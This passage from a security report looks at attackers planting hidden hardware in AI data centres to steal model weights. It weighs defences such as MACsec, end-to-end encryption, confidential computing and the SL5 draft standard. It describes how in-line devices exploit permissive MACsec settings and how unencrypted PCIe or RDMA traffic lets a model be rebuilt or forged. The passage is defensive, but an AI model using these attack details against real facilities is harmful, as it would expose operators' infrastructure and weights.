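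Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. Supermicro later said an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second long article in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

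Bloomberg's story relied largely on unnamed sources, and Bloomberg never produced an altered board. Many engineers thought such an implant was technically possible, but that doesn't show that anyone installed one. The story remains unproven, so it shouldn't count as a known case.

### The record on stolen weights

As of December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026) knew of no confirmed case of an outsider stealing model weights.

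RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked beyond recovery. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases, the copies appear to have come from people the developer had trusted with them. These leaks show that nobody can recall weights once they are public, but they provide little evidence about whether someone could break into a guarded cluster.

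The lack of confirmed thefts is only moderately reassuring, because companies can keep quiet about a breach and may not have found a hidden device. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, noted that most AI companies had no duty to report security incidents. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker had acted alone and had no link to a foreign government.

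Trade coverage of AI data centres mostly discusses risks. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* summarises ten risks compiled by Lava Labs, with hardware tampering ranked most severe, but reports no incidents.

### Would a capable adversary hide hardware in an AI cluster?

The argument that one would do so rests on five premises:

1. The weights are worth the cost of the operation.
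2. Builders, suppliers, maintenance staff or insiders can get a device in.
3. The device can reach something useful.
4. The attacker can get the data out.
5. Easier routes are closed.

The premises depend on one another, so giving each a probability and multiplying the results would be misleading. An adversary who badly wants the weights will spend more on access, and a device that only has to capture a password has very little data to send out.

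#### The weights are worth it

RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so a government with the $1 billion that the SL5 draft standard assumes might do better to train its own model than to steal one. But a country that can't obtain enough accelerators or lacks the necessary expertise may be unable to match a frontier model at any price, and running a stolen copy takes far less hardware than training.

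Time is a bigger problem for the attacker. The NSA implant in Schneier's account took months to make contact, and an operation that starts in a factory could take much longer. By then the model might be out of date. RAND acknowledges that there would also be no reason to steal the model if its developer had already released it publicly.

That objection is weaker against a device that stays in place. A cluster may train or run several generations of models, and a device installed during construction could still be there for the later ones. IAPS also considers sabotage a motive, and a saboteur doesn't need to remove any weights. The premise therefore seems sound when the attacker is a state. It is less convincing for criminals such as those who robbed the banks, because they could turn access to payment systems into cash much more directly than a stolen model.

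#### Someone can get a device in

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's list of attack routes, which has nine categories. The physical routes include placing a portable device, getting past access controls and reaching equipment kept in another location. The most extreme are an armed break-in and a military takeover. Wiretaps are in a separate category. The supply-chain routes run through the equipment and services a developer buys and through vendors with access to the developer's information. The human routes include bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

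This list is good evidence that the routes are feasible, but not that they are likely. RAND included a route if it found a real attack on some digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for attacks that were not public. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies, but most of those who rated the routes commented on fewer than half of them.

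IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, thinks defenders have neglected hardware supply chains. It warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, and that components made in China are especially risky. In choosing its list of urgent problems, IAPS gives priority to attacks that need a state's resources and to defences split among several suppliers, so a problem on the list may still be uncommon.

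The bank cases only weakly support this premise. A courier who can reach a bank's meeting room can't necessarily reach a data hall, where guards control entry and few visitors have a reason to be near the servers. Physical access also exposes the attacker more than remote access does. A hacker can fail many times from another country, but guards can arrest a person carrying a device, and investigators can examine it.

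Insiders and suppliers avoid much of that risk because they have a legitimate reason to handle the equipment. Technicians work on cables and optical modules as part of their job, and companies that build quickly bring in many contractors. Nevo describes people as one of the most common routes of attack and considers hardware protection especially important against insiders who are allowed near the machines.

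Intercepting a delivery might be easier for an AI cluster than for most targets. Only a few organisations order enough accelerators to fill a cluster, so an intelligence agency could probably identify the buyer. It also wouldn't need to target a particular server, since most GPU servers in a cluster do similar work. A state could plausibly gain access through suppliers or insiders, though no public case establishes how often this would succeed.

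#### The device can reach something useful

SecurityWeek reports Lava Labs' view that the fast back-end networks joining accelerators are often unencrypted and poorly monitored, and that equipment on them has broad privileges. If so, a device on a back-end link could read any traffic that crosses it. An attacker would gain more from a storage link, which carries complete checkpoints.

The known devices were much less capable than an in-line device in an AI cluster would need to be. A Raspberry Pi with a phone modem can't keep up with a 400-gigabit link. An in-line device for such a link would need specialised electronics closer to those in a network switch, and it couldn't cause errors or delays that the operator would notice. Researchers have used interposers to extract secrets from servers in laboratories, but they had full control of the machine and could start again if something broke.

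The device doesn't have to read the weights itself. In the bank cases, the criminals used small computers to get onto the network and then attacked other machines with software. A slow device on a cluster's management network could serve the same purpose if it captured a password or reached a controller that can restart servers. The bank cases support the possibility of such an attack fairly well, provided that the management network is poorly protected, but they provide almost no evidence that anyone can copy a model from a back-end cable.

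#### The attacker can get the data out

Both sets of bank criminals used the mobile phone network, so their connections bypassed the firewalls that monitored the banks' internet traffic. Intruders can also go unnoticed on ordinary connections. In 2011, intruders sent 87 gigabytes out of JPL and stayed in its systems for two weeks before anyone noticed, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General.

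Those amounts are small next to a frontier model. The 500 megabytes taken from JPL in the later case are one four-thousandth of a two-terabyte model, and sending a copy of that model at the 2011 intruders' average rate would take almost a year. IAPS adds that people can't memorise terabytes of numbers or mention them in conversation, as they can with an idea.

Other secrets are much smaller than model weights. RAND notes that an engineer could even memorise a model's architecture and leave with it. An attacker who obtains a password or an encryption key may be able to use the cluster's own high-speed connections. A hidden radio is therefore more useful for supporting a longer intrusion than for sending out a whole model. The attacker's ability to extract the weights then depends on how strictly the operator limits outgoing traffic.

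#### Easier routes are closed

This is the weakest premise, because software attacks cost less, can be repeated against many targets and don't require anyone to enter the building. The NASA Office of Inspector General lists six notable attacks on JPL from 2009 to 2018. Its account mentions unauthorised hardware in only one, in which the attackers used the Raspberry Pi and a compromised account. In the other five, attackers exploited weak security settings, outdated software, a misconfigured website and a flaw that JPL did not know about.

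A state would need a good reason to send someone into a data hall, because AI developers have plenty of software to attack instead. Nevo writes that software flaws cause a large share of data intrusions and that leading AI companies' codebases can run to billions of lines. IAPS says that Chinese state-sponsored groups have broken into critical US networks and stayed undetected for months or even years.

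The usual reply is that better software security pushes attackers towards hardware. The NSA material supports this, since the newsletter article recommends interception for some of the agency's hardest targets and the 2013 brief concerns ways into networks that their owners had isolated from others. The NSA had some of the world's best remote hacking capabilities and still found it worthwhile to intercept parcels. An isolated weight enclave could lead an adversary to do the same.

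The Indonesian bank may be another example. Group-IB had investigated the same bank in February 2022 and found that the attackers had compromised more than 30 internal systems, with the earliest traces from November 2017. Two years after that investigation, the same attackers returned with a physical device. They might have changed their method because the old one no longer worked. But investigators never established how the attackers first got in, so the earlier attack could also have involved hardware. A single bank is also limited evidence.

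On this evidence, a rational adversary would first attack most of today's clusters through software and people. Nevo judged that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and protect them from high-priority operations by the most capable states, which implies that easier routes remain open. Hidden hardware becomes more attractive as a developer closes those routes, so it matters most at SL4 and above.

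AI could make hardware attacks more or less attractive relative to software attacks. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, which would make software attacks even cheaper. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, though Nevo expects them to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers do. If defenders catch up, adversaries will have more reason to turn to hardware.

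A developer can't safely wait until then to start checking hardware. An adversary who expects software defences to improve could plant a device during a data centre's construction and leave it there until it is needed. IAPS points out that building in security at the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. It is also much easier to inspect a cable or server before thousands more surround it and a training run depends on it.

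## Protecting every frame with link encryption

MACsec (IEEE 802.1AE) closes the gap that 802.1X leaves by protecting every frame on a link with a secret key that only the two ends hold. An in-line device can still forward the traffic, but it can't read it, and the receiver discards anything the device adds or changes. The protection depends heavily on how the operator configures it, and it covers only one cable at a time. MACsec also isn't available on the fast non-Ethernet links in AI clusters.

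### How the two ends agree on keys

MACsec uses two kinds of key. A long-lived link key lets the two ends recognise each other, and short-lived frame keys protect the traffic. (The standard calls them the connectivity association key and the secure association key.) The link key can come from 802.1X authentication, or an administrator can configure the same secret at both ends. With authentication, Cisco describes the sequence as follows:

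1. The machine and the authentication server complete a method, such as EAP-TLS, that leaves both of them with the same fresh secret.
2. Each computes the link key from that secret.
3. The switch only relayed the exchange and can't compute the key, so the server sends it the link key along with the approval.
4. The switch and the machine exchange messages to discover each other and agree on settings.
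5. The switch generates a frame key, encrypts it under another key derived from the link key, and sends it to the machine.
6. Both ends start using the frame key, and from then on they drop nearly all unprotected traffic.

The calculations are short. Without some fixed labels and lengths, IEEE specifies them as

$$K_{\text{link}} = F(S,\ a_1,\ a_2), \qquad K_{\text{frame}} = F(K_{\text{link}},\ r,\ m,\ n)$$

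where $F$ is a one-way function built on the AES cipher. $S$ is the secret from the authentication, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the hardware addresses of the two ports, $r$ is a random value that the switch generates, $m$ stands for random identifiers that the two ends have chosen, and $n$ counts successive keys. An in-line device can see the addresses, the identifiers and the count. It can't see $S$ or $r$, because neither crosses the link. The device can faithfully forward every message, as it does with 802.1X, and the two machines will still finish with a key that it lacks.

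Replaying an old key exchange also fails. Each end of the link picks a new 96-bit identifier when it starts and numbers the messages it sends. To show that it is live, an end has to send back the other end's current identifier with a recent message number, and a recording of an earlier exchange doesn't contain that combination.

Configuring the secret by hand suits links between switches, where operators are reluctant to depend on an authentication server. IEEE also lets equipment store a link key from an earlier authentication, so that a link can recover while the server is unreachable. But the longer a secret stays in use, the more traffic its theft can expose. Someone who recorded the key exchange and later copied the link key from a switch's settings could decrypt every frame key sent under it and read any traffic they had recorded. Operators can limit the damage by giving each link its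 own secret and changing it regularly.

In the third step, the server sends the link key to the switch over the operator's own network, so a poorly protected path between them could expose the keys of many links at once.

### What MACsec adds to a frame

The sender inserts a tag after the frame's two addresses, encrypts the data that follows, and appends a check value. Nokia's *MACsec 802.1AE header* lists the tag's fields. The important ones here are a packet number, which rises with every frame, and a short number that shows which frame key is in use. The tag can also carry an identifier for the sender. The tag and check value total 32 bytes.

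The usual cipher, AES in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), encrypts the data and calculates the check value in one operation:

$$(C,\ T) = \mathrm{GCM}(K_{\text{frame}},\ N,\ A,\ P)$$

$P$ is the original data and $C$ is its encrypted form. $N$ combines the packet number with the sender's identity. $A$ contains the addresses and the tag, which stay readable, and $T$ is the 128-bit check value. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the frame if the result differs from $T$.

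This exposes an in-line device. If the device adds a frame, it has to supply a valid $T$ without knowing the key, and a random guess has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being correct. The same applies if it changes even one bit of a genuine frame, including the source address.

The device could also resend a genuine frame with its valid check value. The packet number lets the receiver reject the copy. If the receiver has already accepted frame 5,000 and a second copy of frame 4,900 arrives, it discards the copy as out of date. Giving the copy a higher number doesn't help, because $T$ is calculated partly from the number and would no longer match.

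Some networks send urgent frames ahead of others, so a receiver may have to accept some frames with older sequence numbers. A 2017 amendment to IEEE's *Standard for Local and Metropolitan Area Networks*, the MACsec standard, lets a sender use a separate sequence for each priority, so the receiver can enforce strict order within each sequence.

Without MACsec, opening an 802.1X port relies on the assumption that no other equipment is on the link. With MACsec running, it relies only on the weaker assumption that no other equipment has the frame key. If that holds, each frame the switch accepts came from the authenticated machine, whatever else is on the cable.

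MACsec can also alert defenders to possible tampering. Ethernet's own error check first removes nearly all frames damaged by noise, so a frame that passes this check but fails MACsec's is suspicious, although misconfigured keys can produce the same result. On a healthy link, the count of such frames should stay very close to zero, which makes it much easier to monitor than the link drops and traffic patterns that operators without MACsec have to rely on.

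### How fast the packet numbers run out

A sender must never use the same packet number twice with one key. In GCM, two frames with the same key and number reveal information about each other's contents and can help an attacker forge check values. The original MACsec format, which IEEE published in 2006, has a 32-bit packet number. This allows about 4.3 billion frames per key, which seemed like plenty at the time.

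An AI cluster gets through them quickly. With frames that take up about 4,200 bytes on the wire, a 400-gigabit link carries

$$\frac{400 \times 10^9}{4{,}200 \times 8} \approx 11.9 \text{ million frames per second,}$$

so the numbers last for

$$\frac{2^{32}}{11.9 \times 10^6} \approx 361 \text{ seconds,}$$

or about six minutes. IEEE requires a new key once three quarters of the numbers have gone, which here would be every four and a half minutes. Across the 8,192 server links of NVIDIA's full-size design, that makes about 30 key changes per second.

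Smaller frames use up a key faster. Cisco calculates that a 10-gigabit link full of the smallest frames needs a new key after about five minutes. At 400 gigabits per second, the same traffic would need one every seven or eight seconds. The two ends normally exchange key-agreement messages every two seconds, so losing a few messages could stop the link.

A 2013 amendment extended the packet number to 64 bits. At the rate in the example, the numbers would last about 49,000 years, so operators can change keys when they choose. The tag still has room for only the lower 32 bits, so the receiver keeps track of the upper half itself. IEEE warns that a receiver that misses more than about a billion consecutive frames may get the upper half wrong and then reject every later frame. Missing that many frames would take 90 seconds in the example. Normally the two ends would detect the interruption long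 before then, but the standard lets them suspend key agreement for up to two minutes during a software upgrade. Equipment that supports such upgrades therefore sends the upper half explicitly when it resumes.

### What MACsec leaves open

#### Delays, losses and traffic patterns

An in-line device can still delay or drop frames on a link protected by MACsec. Dropping every frame is easy to notice, because the switch ends the MACsec session after about six seconds. According to Cisco, this happens when more than three keep-alive messages, sent every two seconds, go unanswered.

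Delays are harder to catch because a late frame still has a valid check value and, if the device keeps frames in order, an acceptable packet number. IEEE offers an optional safeguard that lets the receiver discard frames more than two seconds late, but it requires key-agreement messages every half second. Two seconds is long enough for a 400-gigabit-per-second link to carry 100 gigabytes, and a saboteur could slow a training run with much shorter delays. Those frames would pass every MACsec check, so the operator would have to notice the loss of performance and trace it to the cable.

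The device can also count frames and record their sizes, times and addresses. IEEE's *802.1AE* status page lists a 2023 amendment, MAC Privacy Protection, which is meant to hide more of this information. But padding traffic to disguise its pattern uses network capacity needed to keep accelerators busy, and hiding the pattern matters far less for protecting model weights than hiding the contents.

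#### Readable traffic inside every switch

MACsec protects one link at a time. A switch decrypts each frame as it arrives and encrypts it again, under a different key, before sending it on. Traffic between two servers might cross three switches, and all three handle it unencrypted. Cisco presents this as an advantage, because the switch can inspect traffic and apply the operator's rules. But an attacker who takes over a switch can also read everything that passes through it.

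In *MACsec hops*, Seaman, the editor of the standard, explains that MACsec protects communication between trusted network equipment but can't stop attacks by that equipment. The designers accepted this limit deliberately, and he describes MACsec as a complement to end-to-end encryption. Protecting each link separately lets switches make permitted changes to a frame, such as adding a VLAN label. It also limits the number of keys each port must hold and avoids the need for new keys when traffic takes a different path.

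Seaman's case for protecting whole frames applies even when the data inside has its own encryption. Most switches learn where each machine is from the source addresses of the frames they forward, so any frame can alter how the network delivers traffic. Encryption between the two computers doesn't prevent this. Seaman points out that someone with access to a link could use false addresses to disrupt a connection whenever it was encrypted, and leave it alone otherwise, until the frustrated user turned the encryption off.

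#### Ports that fall back to unprotected traffic

The most avoidable failure is a port that accepts unprotected traffic when key agreement fails. Cisco describes three settings. Under "Must Not Secure", the switch doesn't attempt MACsec. Under "Should Secure", it attempts MACsec but permits unencrypted traffic if the attempt fails. Under "Must Secure", a failure ends the session, and the switch tries again after a pause.

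"Should Secure" gives no protection against an in-line device. The device can drop the key-agreement messages, though it can't forge them because the two ends authenticate them with a key derived from the link key. When the messages don't arrive, the switch treats the machine as one that doesn't support MACsec and opens the port anyway, leaving the link as weak as it would be with plain 802.1X.

The IEEE standard contains several similar allowances. Equipment can pass unprotected traffic while it waits to learn whether the other end supports authentication. The two ends can use the link key only to confirm an earlier authentication, then send their traffic unprotected. They can also authenticate frames without encrypting them, which stops tampering but lets an in-line device read the traffic. These options have legitimate uses, usually to help an operator introduce MACsec gradually, but a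 setting meant for the first month of a rollout can stay in place for years. An auditor should therefore check what protection live links are using, not just whether the equipment supports MACsec.

Under "Must Secure", a fault in key agreement takes the link down. On a back-end fabric, one dead link can hold up a job on thousands of accelerators, so operators will be tempted to choose the more permissive setting. Spare links are a better solution. Cisco's switches also allow the administrator to define a fallback for failed MACsec sessions, which may reintroduce the permissive setting's weakness even when the policy is "Must Secure".

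#### Weak authentication methods

MACsec keys are only as secure as the authentication that produces them. Gabriel Ryan, a security consultant, told DEF CON in 2018 that MACsec fails when it relies on weak forms of EAP. This follows from the formula for the link key, in which everything depends on $S$. Some older EAP methods protect the underlying password poorly or don't verify the network's identity. An outsider who exploits such a method can authenticate and receive a genuine link key, and MACsec then encrypts the traffic correctly but with the outsider at one end of the link.

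Ryan added that better 802.1X support in peripheral equipment didn't necessarily make ports more secure, because much of that equipment used weak EAP methods. His examples came from ordinary offices, but the power units and management controllers in a data centre could have the same problem. GPU servers and switches can normally avoid it by using EAP-TLS, as long as both sides check the certificates properly. A secret set by hand also avoids it if it is randomly generated rather than a memorable password.

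### What RDMA and InfiniBand check by default

When an RDMA request arrives, the receiving network card checks that it belongs to a known connection, has the expected sequence number, and has the right key for the memory region it names. The card also recalculates an error check. If everything matches, the card carries out the request.

These checks catch faults and keep well-behaved programs out of each other's memory, but none of them uses cryptography. The 32-bit memory key crosses the cable unencrypted, along with the connection number and the sequence number. An in-line device can read all three from a genuine request and calculate a valid error check, so it could forge a request that the card would accept.

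RDMA over Ethernet puts these requests inside ordinary network packets, and an operator can add MACsec or other encryption underneath. InfiniBand uses nearly the same requests on its own kind of link. It divides a network into partitions, and the receiving card checks the partition number in each packet, but that number is readable too. InfiniBand has no widely available counterpart to MACsec, so an operator who needs encryption has to encrypt the data before it reaches the link.

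In *ReDMArk* (2021), Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues injected packets into other machines' RDMA connections, gained unauthorised access to memory, and interrupted service. They also found that some network cards generated memory keys predictably, so an attacker who couldn't see the traffic might still guess a valid key.

The guessing attracted attention because it let an ordinary machine elsewhere on the network mount the attack. Manufacturers can make guessing much harder by choosing keys at random, and the cards in the study are now several generations old. But random keys don't stop an in-line device, which doesn't have to guess. *ReDMArk* is still relevant to this threat because it shows that the protocol has no defence against anyone who can read the link, and newer cards share that weakness unless the operator turns on encryption.

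### Choosing encryption for a cluster's fabric

Several alternatives to MACsec encrypt traffic end to end, so switches along the path cannot read the contents. They differ mainly in how they manage keys.

IPsec, the oldest of these protocols, encrypts packets between two computers or two gateways. Each pair of computers normally agrees on its own keys. If every GPU in a 4,096-GPU cluster needed a protected connection to all the others, there would be about 8.4 million pairs. Real jobs use far fewer, but the number of keys a network card has to store can still become a limit.

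Google designed PSP for its own data centres, where encrypting everything in software used too much processor time, and published the specification in 2022. A receiving card holds a master key and uses it with an index in the packet to compute the key for each connection. Because the card doesn't need to look up a stored key, it can support a very large number of connections.

Ultra Ethernet is an industry consortium's redesign of high-speed Ethernet for AI and scientific computing. Version 1.0 of its specification, released in June 2025, includes a security layer that encrypts traffic between endpoints. Machines working on one job can form a group with a shared key, from which they derive the keys for their traffic. This greatly reduces the work of setting up keys, but an attacker who takes over one machine in the group might be able to read or forge the traffic of the others.

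Encrypted accelerator links protect data travelling directly between accelerators, usually within a rack. NVIDIA's version is NVLink, and a group of its competitors has developed an alternative called UALink. The accelerators encrypt the data themselves, so the server's processor and network card don't have to handle it in readable form.

Published measurements on training workloads are scarce, and no like-for-like test of all five seems to be public. The overheads below are mostly calculated from the packet formats.

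| Method | Ends protected | Where plaintext appears | Cost | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | The two ends of one Ethernet link | Every switch on the path, the network cards and the servers | Up to 32 bytes per frame, or 0.8% of a 4,200-byte frame | Many network cards and switches, but not every fast switch model |
| IPsec | Two computers or two gateways | The endpoints, and any link between a computer and its gateway | Roughly 35 bytes per packet, and more between gateways | Hardware support in recent high-end network cards |
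| PSP | Two computers, with a key for each connection | The network cards and the servers | About 40 bytes per packet | Google's data centres, some recent network cards, and Linux for TCP connections |
| Ultra Ethernet security layer | Two endpoints in a group | The network cards and the servers | Probably similar to PSP; no independent measurement | Early products; buyers need to confirm that the security layer is included |
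| Encrypted accelerator links | Two accelerators | Inside the accelerators, and in link switches if the design decrypts there | NVIDIA claims almost no loss of throughput | NVLink on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and later; an option in the UALink specification |

The extra bytes add little to the large frames of a training run, though they can lengthen the smallest frames by more than a third. Delay may matter more. A switch that waits for the check value before forwarding a 4,200-byte frame delays it by about 84 nanoseconds. Fast switches often avoid that wait by forwarding the start of a frame before the end has arrived. With MACsec on four successive links, the waits would add up to about a third of a microsecond, while encryption between endpoints incurs the wait only once.

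Cisco says encryption at full speed usually requires newer switches, and Seaman explains that it is cheapest when the chips that already move the data also encrypt it. An operator who chooses switches without built-in encryption may have no affordable way to add it to thousands of ports later.

If an operator can deploy only one kind of encryption on an Ethernet back-end fabric, encryption between endpoints is the better choice. It keeps gradients and weights unreadable on every cable and in every switch along the way, whereas MACsec has to work on each link and still exposes the data to the switches. MACsec is more valuable on the management network, where some equipment may not support anything else and the control traffic itself needs protection. Storage traffic is a strong candidate for early encryption because it regularly includes complete checkpoints. A server can also encrypt a checkpoint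 before sending it, so that no readable copy crosses the storage network or reaches the disks.

All the network methods share a weakness at the server. The network card typically decrypts the data before passing it to the accelerator over PCIe, the server's internal connection, so that connection needs its own encryption.

### Encrypted accelerator links in the SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues address this weakness by making the accelerator responsible for encryption. In the SL5 draft standard, accelerators inside a weight enclave must encrypt everything they send over chip-to-chip links and be able to detect changes to that data. They must also authenticate one another before exchanging data, without relying on the server that houses them.

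The draft separately requires end-to-end encryption for data that enters or leaves the accelerator through the server. The accelerator must block the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting incoming data, and it can restore access only after encrypting the results. Under these rules, the server and its network card handle only encrypted data. An in-line device on the back-end fabric would also intercept only encrypted data, even if the fabric had no encryption of its own.

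This design is stronger than MACsec because it doesn't rely on trusting the switches and network cards, but it is much harder to buy. The draft says that current commercial accelerators vary in their security features and fall short of its requirements, and it lists as an open question whether suitable ones will be available in time. Chip features take years to develop, so the draft says AI developers should negotiate with manufacturers while a chip's architecture is still under discussion. An operator building a cluster in 2026 can use existing encrypted links, but can't assume that they meet the SL5 requirements.

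### Links between sites

Cables between buildings are easier to reach than cables in a guarded hall, and MACsec can protect some of these connections. A telecoms company providing Ethernet service between two sites may pass the traffic through many of its own switches, but Seaman explains that the customer's equipment can treat the whole service as a single hop. The customer encrypts at one site and decrypts at the other, and the company's switches forward frames they can't read. The 2017 amendment to MACsec defines dedicated encryption devices for this purpose.

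The SL5 draft standard requires traffic between facilities to pass through at least two in-line encryptors in series, from different suppliers. The second encrypts the output of the first, so someone with access to the cable outside would have to defeat both. The draft bases this requirement on the NSA's "Rule of Two". It is meant to prevent a single flaw in one supplier's firmware, hardware or key management from exposing the traffic.

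The benefit depends on how different the two products are. Two manufacturers might use the same encryption chip or software library, in which case one flaw could affect both. The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers or companies, so a careful buyer would also ask which components each product uses. The keys also need separate management, since an administrator who controls both encryptors could undo both layers.

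Each encryptor must meet at least Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Level 3 includes protection against physical tampering. According to the draft, governments and their contractors can obtain encryptors certified to a higher NSA standard, called Type 1, which may be preferable if a government is willing to cooperate. The draft does not settle whether Level 3 is good enough against the attackers it describes, or how to provide spare capacity when encryptors block all traffic after a fault. "Must Secure" creates the same conflict between security and availability on a single port.

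Two encryptors at the boundary do not protect the cables behind them. A device between a server and the first encryptor could read anything the server sent unencrypted. The encryption inside the building therefore has to work independently of the encryption between buildings.

The draft also expresses doubt that long-distance connections can be made safe enough, even with several validated encryptors in series. That doubt is reasonable. An attacker on a long cable has plenty of time and privacy, and can record encrypted traffic in the hope of breaking it or stealing a key later. The encryptors are also obvious targets, and states have already tampered with network equipment during delivery.

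For this reason, the draft doesn't let weight enclaves at different sites connect directly over a network. Any transfer too large for an enclave's outbound bandwidth cap must travel on encrypted physical media, such as a case of drives. This would severely restrict training across several sites. In the draft's speculative example, sites doing reinforcement learning exchange gradients by courier once a day. For a two-terabyte gradient, that averages about 185 megabits per second, less than a two-thousandth of the capacity of one back-end link. Developers would need training methods that tolerate much less frequent exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues have asked for evidence on whether network connections could be made secure after all, and on how distributed training might work if they can't.

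## Devices inserted inside the server, and what attestation can prove

Encrypting traffic on a network cable protects it only until it reaches the network card. The data then travels through the server over short electrical connections between the card, the processor, the memory and the accelerators. An interposer, a device inserted into one of these connections, can read any unencrypted data that crosses it. Chip makers now encrypt many of these connections, but in 2025 researchers used cheap hardware to defeat the encryption of server memory and extract the keys that processors use to prove their identity.

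### The paths inside a server

When an inference server loads a model, the network card receives the weights from storage and decrypts them. It usually writes them to the server's main memory, and the accelerator then copies them into its own memory. The card and the accelerator connect to the processor over PCIe, while main memory connects over the memory bus. Some systems let the card write directly to the accelerator, so the weights skip main memory but still cross PCIe.

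Main memory and PCIe cards plug into sockets, and technicians replace them routinely, so an attacker could fit an interposer between the part and its socket. Reaching the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory would be much harder because it shares a package with the chip.

Once a model loads, its weights mostly stay in that package. During inference, PCIe carries prompts, answers and commands. An interposer meant to copy weights from PCIe therefore has to capture them when a server starts, saves a checkpoint or receives updated weights during reinforcement learning.

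### Recovering neural networks from PCIe traffic

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) showed that unencrypted PCIe traffic can reveal a complete neural network. The paper considered a company that sells its model inside a product, such as a surveillance system, to a customer who has the hardware on site and could copy the model to avoid the annual licence fee. It assumed that the processor and graphics card were well protected and only the connection between them was exposed.

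The researchers first ran models they already knew, to learn how the card's undocumented commands corresponded to the layers of a network. They then recorded the traffic while a target model processed a single image. Only 1 to 2% of the millions of packets were useful. They put these in order and rebuilt the model from them in 5 to 17 minutes. They tested three small image-recognition models on three NVIDIA consumer graphics cards and got the same accuracy on every card.

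| Model | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST model (handwritten digits) | 8 | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% |
| VGG16 | 60 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% |
| ResNet-20 | 72 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% |

The copies differed slightly in structure. For example, they lacked dropout layers, which do nothing outside training and so leave no sign in the traffic.

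The main limit was how much traffic the instrument could record. It held 4 gigabytes in each direction, slightly too little for a 500-megabyte version of VGG16, because the commands and packet headers took up far more room than the weights. If 16 accelerators shared a two-terabyte model, each would load 125 gigabytes, and an interposer on one of them would see only a sixteenth of the model. Zhu and colleagues suggested using a larger instrument or combining several partial recordings, but did not test either on a large model. Their study is good evidence that PCIe traffic contains everything needed to rebuild a model, but it does not show that anyone could do so in a current AI cluster.

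### Confidential computing on accelerators

Encryption was the first defence that Zhu and colleagues considered, but ordinary graphics cards at the time could not decrypt what the processor sent. NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators have since gained this ability as part of confidential computing, which means running work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a protected area of a processor or accelerator meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. In the simplest arrangement, a server protects data on its way to the accelerator as follows:

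1. The processor starts a virtual machine, a self-contained system with its own software, and encrypts the memory it uses. The rest of the server's software can't read that memory.
2. The accelerator blocks outside access to its own memory.
3. Software inside the virtual machine checks the accelerator's identity and agrees on session keys with it.
4. The software encrypts the data and leaves it in an ordinary area of memory called a bounce buffer. The accelerator copies it from there and decrypts it.

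An interposer on PCIe then captures only encrypted data. The encryption in the fourth step takes processor time, so NVIDIA recommends a recent version of the encryption software, which it says benefits bounce-buffer systems most.

Coverage varies by accelerator generation. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed bounce-buffer support for a single Hopper or Blackwell B200 accelerator. For larger jobs, it listed a mode called Protected PCIe, which covers eight Hopper accelerators and the four switches that join them. NVIDIA encrypts direct links between accelerators only from Blackwell onwards, so the Hopper accelerators in that mode exchange unencrypted data with one another.

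Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has what NVIDIA calls the first trusted execution environment to span a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 processors, along with all the links between accelerators. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the rack runs at close to its unencrypted speed and that customers won't have to change their code, though NVIDIA's operations guide says some features of the company's programming tools don't work in this mode.

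Outsiders can't easily verify such claims. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the public information about the design as fragmented and incomplete. The only open-source component was part of the driver. The researchers tested what they could reach and offered reasoned guesses about the rest. They also found security weaknesses and reported them to NVIDIA.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE to isolate the accelerator's memory and verify its code. An attacker who defeats the processor's protection with an interposer may therefore get past the accelerator's as well. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that commercial designs are not meant to stop physical attacks.

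### Flaws in PCIe's own encryption

PCIe also has built-in link encryption, called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which does roughly for a connection inside the server what MACsec does for a network cable. Like MACsec, it uses AES-GCM, and it is meant to detect altered or replayed packets.

In December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) described three flaws in the specification:

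- A missing check may let someone reorder encrypted packets so that the receiver uses out-of-date data.
- When a request times out, the receiver may later accept the wrong data as the answer to a different request.
- When a connection changes hands or gets new keys, packets left over from the earlier session may take effect in the new one.

None of the flaws reveals the encryption key. CERT describes the danger as corrupted or out-of-date data, which would matter more to a saboteur than to a thief. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) adds that the second and third flaws could expose data to the wrong security domain.

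AMD rated each flaw 1.8 out of 10 for severity, partly because an attacker needs local or physical access and a high level of privilege. That rating makes sense for most buyers, but it is less reassuring here because someone who has installed an interposer on a PCIe connection already has physical access.

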